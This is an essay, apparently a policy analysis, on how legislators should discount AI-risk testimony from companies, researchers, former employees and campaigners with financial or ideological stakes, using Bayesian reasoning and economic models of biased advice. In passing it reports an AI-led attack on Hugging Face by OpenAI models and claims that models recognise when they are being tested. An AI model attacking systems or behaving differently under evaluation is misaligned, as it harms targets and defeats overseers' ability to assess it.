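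Some doubt is also well argued and comes from people without an obvious financial stake. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They conclude that governments should not act on speculative estimates. Their premise is hard to dispute, but it applies to an estimate of 0.1% as much as to one of 20%. The real disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof when nobody can estimate the risk, and people can disagree about that without a financial motive.

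A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would still happen 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so engineers could not rule out such a risk from the record alone. A hundred safe flights would have been much stronger evidence, because at that level of risk the chance of such a run is about 1 in 38,000. AI developers don't build up a record that long with one unchanged system. Each new model is more capable than the last, so the good behaviour of earlier models is weaker evidence about how the next one will behave.

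A call for more evidence therefore resembles the tobacco companies' tactics more for some risks than for others. Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, said there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". Researchers can test that now by comparing how an AI system treats different groups of applicants, and a company that uses such a system can help or hinder them. A witness could reasonably call an AI-led cyberattack hypothetical in 2024, but a witness who still does so after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 is ignoring evidence.

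Some harms are also easier to prove than others. Testing whether a chatbot makes openly racist statements is fairly easy. Casper and his co-authors point out that models trained not to make such statements still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to measure. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* adds that most safety studies use standardized laboratory tests, far from the conditions in which people use AI. Lawmakers who act only on firmly established findings will mostly address the harms that are easiest to test for.

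### Undisclosed ties in a paper about evidence

In September 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy*. They argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy" to address them. Casper and colleagues found that the paper did not disclose five of the 17 researchers' ties to for-profit companies. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl) and Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale). Future AI rules might affect any of these businesses.

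In October 2024 the authors added a note to the paper saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave only their personal views. The note did not name the companies, so readers still could not tell which authors had a stake in which companies.

The group disclosed much more when a revised version appeared in the journal Science in July 2025. Its acknowledgements list for-profit ties for eight of the 20 authors, including Li, Liang and Stoica, but none for Pineau or Varoquaux, whose earlier ties may have ended by then. The list also includes four original authors whom Casper and his co-authors had not counted: Sanjeev Arora, who worked part-time at Meta; Yejin Choi, who was a consultant to Nvidia; Sanmi Koyejo, who had co-founded Virtue AI; and Dawn Song, who had founded Oasis Labs. The acknowledgements don't give start dates for these ties, but if any existed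 in September 2024, the count of five was too low.

The Science version addresses the larger argument, conceding that people have sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction and giving tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. It does not answer the complaint about affiliations. The disagreement seems to have been friendly, since Casper and his co-authors thank Bommasani and Song for discussions.

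The ties probably don't explain the paper's conclusions. Most of the 17 people who signed it were not among the five. The paper also prioritised more transparency about how companies design AI and better monitoring of the harm it does after release. The 2025 version went further and recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. A company that wanted only delay would be unlikely to ask for that. But a lobbyist could quote the sentence about a high evidentiary standard against almost any bill, and would likely present it as the view of independent academics. A legislator who knew Li only as a Stanford professor would have had no reason to ask how a bill might affect World Labs.

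### Safety work as a reason to wait

A company can acknowledge a danger and still reassure policymakers by saying that it is already dealing with it. Yew and Judge argue that companies can use safety research to steer governments towards voluntary standards. They build on a 2003 paper by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who showed how programmers could design software to reduce the law's burden on its users, as file-sharing networks tried to do with copyright.

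Yew and Judge's best example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. In its voluntary safety policy, Anthropic says such tests provide "strong evidence" of what a model can do. But in his 2024 letter about SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI also called the science of risk evaluation "nascent" in a reply to a government request for comment. Yew and Judge describe a loop in which the tests are rigorous enough for companies to regulate themselves but too immature to write into law. Further research then makes self-regulation look more scientific without bringing binding rules any closer.

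The two claims are easier to reconcile than this suggests. A developer might trust a test enough to delay its own model, yet expect to replace the test within months. A law that specified that test would then soon be out of date, but a law can require testing without specifying the tests. The immaturity of the science is therefore a good argument only against detailed rules. By June 2026 Amodei was asking for compulsory outside testing and for government power to block releases, so he did not treat that immaturity as a permanent objection.

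Officials may also take a safety technique's name too literally. Yew and Judge cite a European Parliament document on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model by having AI judge its answers against a list of written principles. The document stated that the method "ensures" the AI follows those principles. No training method can guarantee that, and an official who believes otherwise will see less need for supervision.

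Yew and Judge explain how a company could use safety work to avoid oversight, and give examples of companies presenting it in ways that would help them do so. They don't claim that these techniques fail to protect anyone, or show that such presentations led a regulator to drop a planned rule. Even the European exemption for open-source software, which followed Google's request, may have had other causes.

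### Two attempts to study capture

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, when Washington was still discussing licences for AI models. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, whereas public debate about capture was then mostly about large companies seeking strict rules to keep out competitors. The experts described, for example, exemptions for particular companies and duties placed on businesses that use AI models rather than on those that develop them. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies exerted influence through agenda-setting, which means shaping what policymakers discuss.

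Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Their worry about weak rules looks perceptive after the 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws, but 17 people cannot represent a whole field. The researchers chose them partly by convenience and referral, and invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Company employees might have described the same meetings as technical advice. The interviews are best read as a record of what outside observers feared in early 2024.

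The second study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), looked at news coverage. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying and playing down harms, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Alongside these, they found the argument that "regulation stifles innovation" in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to national interest and competitiveness were also common.

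These figures cannot show how much capture there is, which Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection researchers had compiled on capture, and the other 75 came from Reuters, published around the time of major AI summits. The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but 3% of the second, and the argument about innovation appeared in 24% and 13%, respectively.

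Classifying the articles also required considerable judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they initially identified the same set of mechanisms in only 21 of the 100. In 35 articles they had no mechanism in common. They settled their differences by discussion, which corrects oversights but can let one reader persuade the other.

A deeper problem is what Birhane's team counts as capture. They include breaking copyright law, which a company can do without influencing any regulator. They also include undermining or minimising risks, so a company could add to the total by honestly arguing that a danger is small. The team also did not examine whether any of this led to bad policy, as the definition used by Wei and his co-authors requires.

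The study's articles included ten high-profile cases of people moving between government and industry. In four of them, officials still owned a stake in a company while in office. Officials who hear reassuring testimony may therefore have a financial reason to want it to be true.

The critics of industry reassurance also draw on each other's work. Tran and colleagues cite Casper, Birhane, and Yew and Judge. Yew and Judge thank Casper for suggesting a term. The critics' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

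### Opposing a bad rule

Companies often reply that opposing a bad rule is not capture. They are right under the definition Wei and colleagues use, even if a company opposes the rule only to protect its profits. Some of SB 1047's opponents may have been correct that the bill would do more harm than good, but a legislator couldn't tell from their finances and would have to judge the bill itself.

The other measures a witness opposes can help to distinguish a sceptic from someone trying to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to speed up rules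 that produce evidence, such as registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, the researchers judged that the European Union had adopted 14 of 15 such measures at least in part, and that the United States had fully adopted one, a government AI institute.

Witnesses can support incident reporting without contradicting their claim that the evidence is too thin for a ban, but if they oppose reporting too, they are asking lawmakers to wait for information while opposing a way to get it.

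People can also have honest objections to process rules. One is that the information these rules produce will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and his co-authors answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is the purpose of evidence. They are less convincing on cost. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which may be true of registering a model, but their list also includes independent risk assessments. A start-up could support incident reporting and still have good reason to resist the fixed cost of a compulsory audit.

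A committee can also ask a witness who wants more evidence how much would be enough. In a 2025 Science article, Bommasani's group suggested deciding in advance which findings should lead to which government response. Sceptics should find this easy to accept, since they expect that the alarming findings will never appear. Companies already make such promises in their safety policies, which Yew and Judge criticise for being voluntary. A company can rewrite its policy when a result is inconvenient, which it could not do with a law unless the legislature agreed.

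## Career and ideological stakes of researchers, former employees and campaigners

Many people who advise lawmakers on AI risk do not run a company. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited three of them, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, to brief senators in private. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). The briefing therefore excluded the companies' interests, but the speakers had commitments of their own. Hinton is one of the field's most prominent critics, and Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has argued for greater caution for years. Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face attack and could at least report her findings. Sanders, who chose the speakers, wanted to ban superintelligence and invited no well-known sceptic.

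### Grants and standing in universities

A scientist can become famous on either side of a controversy, as Bero and Grundy say, but once she is known for one side, her reputation depends on it. It would be awkward for Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who called their book *AI Snake Oil*, to announce that AI may soon take over the world, and just as awkward for Yoshua Bengio to announce that it won't.

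Grants can also favour one side. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, gave $5.5 million in 2016 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. It had given the centre another $11 million by the end of 2023, according to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from December 2023. Russell warned the Senate about AI in the summer of 2023. A senator could reasonably have wanted to know about the money, though Open Philanthropy probably chose the centre because of views Russell already held.

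Academics who study AI's present harms, such as racial bias, compete for attention and grants with people who warn of extinction. One of these academics, Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, dismissed a study by Open Philanthropy-funded researchers that suggested chatbots could help people make bioweapons. She told Politico that anyone could find the same information with Google. Researchers can test that claim without settling which side's funding is more suspect. They can give one group of volunteers a chatbot and another only a search engine, and compare how far each gets.

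### What safety organisations live on

An organisation that works on catastrophic AI risk needs donors who think the risk is serious. If its own research showed that the danger was tiny, it would have trouble paying its staff. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, described similar pressure in her own field. She told Politico that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pushed researchers to present issues as catastrophic to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016, and that the funder had not paid it to work on existential risks. This answers the suggestion that money created the centre's interest in the subject. Connell's account is the only evidence that money later affected how researchers described their findings,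 and the centre's reply doesn't settle whether it did.

Some donors to AI safety groups also own shares in AI developers, so these groups can benefit from developers' success as well as from alarm about AI. Anthropic's seven co-founders were each worth about $14 billion in October 2026 and have promised to give most of it away, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A 20% fall in the share price would have cut their combined fortune by almost $20 billion. If much of this money goes to AI safety, the organisations that hope to receive it have reason to want both a worried public and a high Anthropic share price. A strict halt to AI development could be consistent with their beliefs but reduce their funding.

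Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack and runs on a $36 million grant. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of such funding depends on two companies' stock market listings. An investigator whose future donors hold shares in developers could have a reason to go easy on those developers. But Redwood was investigating OpenAI, and a donor with shares in Anthropic might not mind bad news about a rival.

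A campaigner may also own part of a business that her bill would help. Suppose the head of a safety charity sponsors a bill that requires audits, and owns a tenth of a start-up that sells auditing software. If the bill would add $20 million to the start-up's value, she would gain $2 million. She can remove this conflict by selling her shares, which is how Bero and Grundy's first test is supposed to work. Her critics could then no longer say she would profit, although she would be as committed to the bill as before. If she had always believed in audits, that belief might explain both the charity and the start-up, and the sale would show that she wanted the bill even without the money, though it would be weaker evidence if she sold only after a journalist had found out about the shares.

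### Paying for staff in Congress

A funder can also influence lawmakers without giving testimony. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI and biosecurity staff in congressional offices, including all three Senate offices that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had asked to help him investigate AI. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had founded and financed the organisation. It was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members believe that AI could wipe out humanity. Staff can suggest witnesses, draft senators' questions and summarise the answers, so a shared outlook among them could affect a hearing.

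The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that it was a mistake to treat his group's focus on catastrophic risks as a dismissal of other research. He recalled people calling the group's pandemic work speculative before COVID. He also acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" about AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to the movement, said its members believed what they were saying and accused its critics of being "astroturfed activists" themselves.

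Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, accepted that people who warned of existential threats were sincere, but wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate facial recognition. If one funder pays for many of the advisers on a subject, lawmakers may hear a lot about the dangers that funder worries about and little about others, even if every adviser is honest. Companies' own lobbyists can correct some of this imbalance, but they have no particular reason to bring up facial recognition either.

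Some critics spoke to Politico anonymously because they feared losing money from groups linked to the movement. Their fear suggests that grants can discourage dissent. Their anonymity also means that readers can't check who they were or what they stood to gain.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an October 2026 investigation by a Stanford student paper, alleged that a network including political action committees, charities and research groups had made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Coordination is normal in politics, and tobacco-control campaigners coordinated too. It would matter to a legislator mainly because ten groups that share a donor and a plan give her less independent evidence than ten groups that reached the same view separately.

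### People who left

Daniel Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI. On 30 September 2026 he told a Senate subcommittee that he had resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a chance of about 50% that AI companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He asked the companies to be far more transparent and to spend perhaps 10% of their computing power on AI research and development, instead of around half.

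Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI to criticise it could lose money, because the company threatened to cancel former employees' vested equity. Kokotajlo did not mention equity in his opening statement. A senator could usefully have asked what terms he had left on and whether he still owned shares. If he did, his proposal to slow OpenAI's research could cost him money.

He now has a different stake as leader of the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit known for forecasting that AI will advance very quickly. If progress stalled for ten years, the organisation would lose much of its standing, so he has a reason to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of rapid progress. Naming a date gives some protection against this bias, because a dated forecast is easier to prove wrong than a claim that something will happen "soon". That protection is limited when the forecast is a 50% probability, which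 a single outcome can't refute.

Jacob Coxon's sacrifice is better documented. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." This is true, but Mills (2026) adds in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. An industry-wide slowdown would probably reduce the value of that equity, so he has a reason to play down the danger, but he has not done so.

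He gained attention instead. His resignation post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and by November he was urging a slowdown in a conversation at Stanford (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). He could hardly have counted on such an audience when he resigned, but it might now lose interest if he became less worried. He did concede to Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Campaigners who quote him on extinction should quote this as well, since he was in a position to observe it.

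On 5 October, Coxon and Kokotajlo appeared before the New York City Council with Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. The council was considering ten bills to regulate AI. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon thought humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, while Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Staff from four companies would not or could not give any figure for the worst case.

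Coxon came voluntarily, whereas the council had subpoenaed the other two. A subpoena can be evidence that a witness did not seek to testify, but it is weak evidence in Kokotajlo's case, because he had thanked the Senate for a similar opportunity five days earlier. Turner had a grievance against Google as well as his beliefs. He had tried to stop the company from signing a deal with the Pentagon by sending 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind. Google signed while its policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. Turner told the council that he felt "ashamed of Demis and of working at Google". His anger is a reason to ask Google for its account of the deal, but it has much less bearing on whether one in three is a sensible estimate.

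### People who stayed

Employees who warn about AI while keeping their jobs and shares are harder to assess. In late July 2026 workers at the leading developers asked the US government, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to help build the tools for a slowdown. More than 1,200 had signed by 29 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some went further in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

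akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list posted the day before, had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders had signed, so an Anthropic employee needed little courage to sign, since she was agreeing with her bosses. Even so, the 533 were only about a tenth of the roughly 5,300 people the company employed in November, and nobody knows what the others thought. Across all the companies, 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that some of them expected signing to harm them.

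Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the statement, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he did so simply because he agreed with it, and that he believed every signatory he knew was sincere. He also suspected that people who alleged ulterior motives were partly afraid to face the danger, but this is a guess about motives, like the ones he objects to.

Some senior staff spoke for themselves in September, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He said that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He argued for voluntary slowdowns and for shared safety thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*). Meanwhile, OpenAI was publishing details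 of how AI had accelerated its own research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks said that developers carried on partly because of "commercial incentives" and partly because they believed less responsible companies would otherwise build the technology. Common Dreams quoted both men. Marks's admission about commercial incentives could embarrass his employer, while his other reason flatters Anthropic by casting it as the responsible company. Both men warned about extinction, and neither asked for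 a slowdown in the remarks quoted, though Hubinger had signed the July statement.

Anthropic's employees held a combined $232 billion in equity after the company's stock market debut in November, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million per employee, but the shares are not split equally, and a typical employee has far less if the total includes the co-founders.

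Suppose a slowdown would wipe $1 million off a researcher's $5 million in shares. If her signature raises the probability of a slowdown by only one in ten thousand, her expected loss from signing is $100. She therefore gives up far less by speaking than the size of her shareholding suggests. The more serious risk is to her job, because employees who leave usually also lose their unvested shares. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired for allegedly sharing confidential information, had signed in July. No public evidence connects the firing to her signature, but colleagues may still have suspected a link.

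### Shading advice to look unbiased

A witness who doesn't want to deceive anyone may still misreport her beliefs so that people will trust her next time. The economist Stephen Morris modelled this in *Political Correctness* (2001). His example is a social scientist who concludes that affirmative action is a bad policy, but hesitates to say so to the government because it might think she is racist and ignore her later advice.

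The model has two rounds. In each, an adviser sees imperfect evidence about the state of the world and tells a decision-maker what she has seen. The decision-maker doesn't know whether the adviser shares her aims or is biased and always wants to push her one way. After the first round, the decision-maker learns the truth and revises her opinion of the adviser. An honest adviser cares about this opinion because she wants the decision-maker to listen in the second round.

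To apply this to AI, suppose that 20% of advisers are alarmists who always call the risk high. The rest are honest and see worrying evidence half the time. If the honest advisers report what they see, 60% of all advisers will say "high" (the 20% who are alarmists and half of the other 80%), and a third of those will be alarmists. So when an honest adviser says "high", a policymaker who can't tell the two types apart should raise the probability that she is an alarmist from 20% to 33%. If she says "low", that probability falls to zero.

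An adviser who warns of high risk loses some reputation even if she turns out to be right. If honest advisers read the evidence correctly three times out of four and the risk turns out to be high, an adviser who said "high" still has a 25% chance of being an alarmist, because all the alarmists said "high" but only three-quarters of the honest advisers did. An honest scientist may therefore say "low" today to keep her influence for a more important decision. Morris showed that if advisers care enough about future influence, their advice carries no information at all.

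In posts quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Coxon similarly said that many executives and senior researchers phrase things in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, lawmakers who read only the public statements will underestimate how worried these people are. But nobody outside those conversations can check his claim, and people sometimes exaggerate in private too.

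A former OpenAI researcher may feel pressure to sound more alarmed than she is, because lawmakers may suspect her of protecting her old friends or her shares, and sounding alarmed can dispel that suspicion. If she thinks the risk is 5%, she may be tempted to call it "serious" and leave out the number. With a current employee, some listeners think her shares make her complacent, and others think her warnings are marketing. Whether she overstates or understates the risk depends on which suspicion bothers her more, so a committee can't correct for the bias just by knowing her employer.

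Signing anonymously can't earn anyone a reputation for independence, so the 267 anonymous signatures are more convincing in this one respect than those of colleagues who signed publicly. A committee could also ask a developer's staff for confidential estimates before asking any of them to testify.

### Whether to discount belief like money

Suppose a senator finds the evidence for an AI takeover weak, and a researcher tells her it is strong. The senator replies that the researcher belongs to the AI safety movement and would naturally say so. But the researcher joined the movement because she found that same evidence strong. The senator has therefore used her own reading of the evidence against the researcher twice, first to doubt the claim and then to doubt the person making it.

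Financial interests raise this problem less. A researcher who follows the evidence would hold different beliefs if the evidence were different, whereas a shareholder would own the same shares either way. If people always formed their beliefs by following the evidence, there would be no reason to discount those beliefs.

Some people join a movement because their friends are in it, and only then learn the arguments. Politico described young effective altruists in Washington who lived together in group houses, and many worked for organisations that the same donors supported. A member who stopped believing in the danger from AI could lose her job, her home and her friends within a few months, so she might reasonably avoid looking hard for reasons to change her mind.

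Self-selection can also make a field look more united than the evidence justifies. Suppose 100 people begin to study AI risk, 80 of them already worried. After a year, ten of the 80 have stopped worrying and leave the field, as do the 20 who were never worried. The 70 who remain are all worried, although 30 of the 100 who examined the evidence were not. Self-selection affects sceptics too. Someone who thinks talk of an AI takeover is nonsense is unlikely to spend years studying it, and may therefore never meet the best arguments for taking it seriously.

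A change of mind is some evidence that a belief responds to facts, but loyalty to a group can also change minds. Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term, as Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He gave this warning while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, in a week when many of his colleagues were giving the same warning.

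Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher for almost five years, also changed his mind. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), he recalls expecting language models to mature into a limited and safe technology, as earlier kinds of AI had. He now thinks that if they escape human control they will probably destroy humanity, and that slowing development won't be enough to prevent it. Readers can assess his reasons without trusting him, and he concedes some opposing points, such as that AI has not yet sped up every part of AI research.

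However, one of Selsam's arguments would make his belief very hard to correct. He says that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave if nobody could control them. Kokotajlo told the Senate much the same. This may well be true, and developers themselves report that models recognise tests. But it means that test results can still alarm Selsam but no longer reassure him. A committee could ask whether he would change his mind if AI agents worked unsupervised for several years without another attack like the one on Hugging Face. If he answered that those agents were still under human control, the committee would have to judge his argument on its logic, because no later observation short of disaster could count against it.

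## How much to discount an interested claim

A regulator who knows that a witness has a stake can use probability theory to work out how far his claim should change her mind, but only if she can also estimate how likely he was to make the claim if it is true and how likely if it is false.

Take a regulator who thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model poses a high risk and a 90% chance that the risk is low. An adviser who has studied the model warns her that the risk is high. The probability that he is right, given his warning, is the probability of a high risk and a warning together, divided by the overall probability of a warning:

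P(high | warning) = P(high) × P(warning | high) ÷ P(warning)

The formula for a low risk is the same, with "low" in place of "high". Dividing the first formula by the second removes P(warning) and leaves Bayes' rule in its odds form:

P(high | warning) ÷ P(low | warning) = [P(high) ÷ P(low)] × [P(warning | high) ÷ P(warning | low)]

The odds that the risk is high after the warning (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if the risk is high, divided by its probability if the risk is low.

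The regulator's prior odds that the risk is high are 1 to 9. A competent adviser with no stake might warn her with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low. His warning then has a likelihood ratio of 9, so her odds should rise to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%.

An adviser with a stake in alarm, such as a share in a firm that sells safety audits, might still warn with probability 0.9 if the risk is high, but also with probability 0.6 if it is low. The ratio of these probabilities then falls to 1.5, the odds of high risk become 1.5 to 9, and the policymaker's estimate rises only from 10% to about 14%. If the adviser would warn regardless, the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 10%.

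Counting cases gives the same answers. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous. The disinterested adviser would warn about 90 of these and 90 of the 900 safe ones, so half of his warnings would be right. The adviser with the audit firm would warn about 90 dangerous models and 540 safe ones, so only one in seven of his warnings would be right. He notices danger as often as the disinterested adviser, but his warning is weaker evidence because he also warns about most of the safe models.

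Discounting therefore means moving the likelihood ratio towards 1, not reducing the witness's own figure. A senator who thinks the risk is 15% and halves every number she hears from interested parties will go wrong when an alarmist says 20%. Halving gives her 10%, so his warning would make her less worried.

### Statements against interest

The adviser with the audit firm will sometimes say that the risk is low, even though this could cost him business. If he always calls the risk either high or low, he calls it low with probability 0.1 when it is high and 0.4 when it is low. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, so when he says the risk is low, the regulator's odds that it is high fall from 1:9 to 1:36, or a probability of about 3%.

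| Adviser | What he says | Probability if risk is high | Probability if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Regulator's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | Warning | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 50% |
| Stake in alarm | Warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Warns regardless | Warning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| No stake | Reassurance | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Stake in alarm | Reassurance | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2.7% |

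The interested adviser's warning raises the regulator's estimate from 10% to about 14%, while his reassurance lowers it to about 3%. He warns 63% of the time and reassures 37% of the time, and her two possible estimates, weighted by those frequencies, must average to her original 10%. If she plans to discount his warnings, she must therefore also plan to let his reassurance change her estimate. She can ignore both only if the facts don't affect which one he gives.

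In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled how a rational decision-maker should use imperfect advice and found that, under some reasonable conditions, she should prefer sources that share her bias. A leader who favours a plan learns little when a like-minded adviser approves of it, but if that adviser tells her to drop it, she probably should. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's model to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser gives a leader information that a neutral adviser cannot.

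The table seems to contradict this, because the neutral adviser's reassurance lowers the estimate further (to 1.2%) than the interested adviser's does (to 2.7%). This happens because the example gives both advisers the same probability, 0.1, of reassuring when the risk is high. A real stake in alarm would probably make an adviser reluctant to reassure anyone, including when the risk is high. If the interested adviser's probability of reassuring in that case were only 0.02, the ratio would be 0.05 and the estimate would fall to about 0.6%. A statement against interest is therefore stronger evidence than a neutral expert's statement only when the witness would hardly ever make it by mistake.

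Politicians can benefit from the same effect. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) model a government that knows better than voters what a policy will achieve, and voters who are unsure of the government's ideology. When a party proposes a policy its opponents have always wanted, voters have less reason to attribute it to ideology and more reason to think circumstances require it. This is why President Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could open relations with China. In a 1995 draft, they give other examples, including Menachem Begin, the hawkish Israeli prime minister who gave up the Sinai peninsula for peace with Egypt.

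The draft also gives lawmakers reason to be careful with small concessions. In one version of the model, moderate right-wing policies are still more likely to come from right-wing parties, and only extreme right-wing policies are more likely to come from the left. Similarly, an executive who tells a committee that AI will "create new risk areas", as Altman wrote in 2025, concedes very little, because a witness who merely wanted to sound balanced would say the same. Cukierman and Tommasi add that a government's proposal isn't cheap talk, meaning a nonbinding statement that the listener cannot check, because announcing a policy commits the government to some extent. A statement at a hearing usually commits the witness to much less.

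A statement against interest also informs lawmakers only about facts. Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish issues that depend on information, on which everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, on which they can't. If a chip maker's chief executive told the Senate that AI might well cause a catastrophe, a senator should become more worried. If his bias were the opposite of the audit-firm owner's, so that he would warn with probability 0.4 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low, her estimate of the chance that the risk is high would rise from 10% to 31%. She would still have to judge for herself whether faster medical progress is worth that risk.

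A committee can apply these adjustments only if it knows which way a witness's stake biases the testimony. That is fairly clear for a chip maker but often unclear for a developer. If the committee can't tell, it should give the developer's warning neither the bonus nor the full discount.

### A motive does not make a claim false

A motive can be a reason to give a statement no weight, but it is not evidence that the statement is false. The adviser who would warn whether or not the risk was real leaves the regulator's estimate at 10%, where it started, rather than lowering it to 5%.

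Concluding that a claim is false because the speaker has an interest in it combines two fallacies. The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from. *Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* describes it as treating the reason someone believes a thing as if it were the reason the thing is true. A circumstantial ad hominem attacks the speaker's situation instead of the claim, and *Arguments X*, a textbook chapter from Indiana University, lists pointing out a conflict of interest as one form. "Anthropic would profit from licensing, so AI is not dangerous" commits both fallacies, as does "Nvidia profits from selling chips, so AI is dangerous".

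*Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* goes on to say that the origin of a proposition has no bearing on its truth. This is right, but if the regulator takes the adviser's word for something, her evidence is the fact that he said it, and how good that evidence is depends on who he is. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* gives examples of both fallacious and legitimate ad hominem arguments. A senator can fairly tell a witness that she learned nothing from his warning because he would have given it whether or not it was true. She then has to rely on whatever other evidence she has.

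The same limit applies to the charge that extinction warnings serve regulatory capture. Proof that executives give these warnings purely for profit would be a reason to set them aside, but not evidence that the risk is low.

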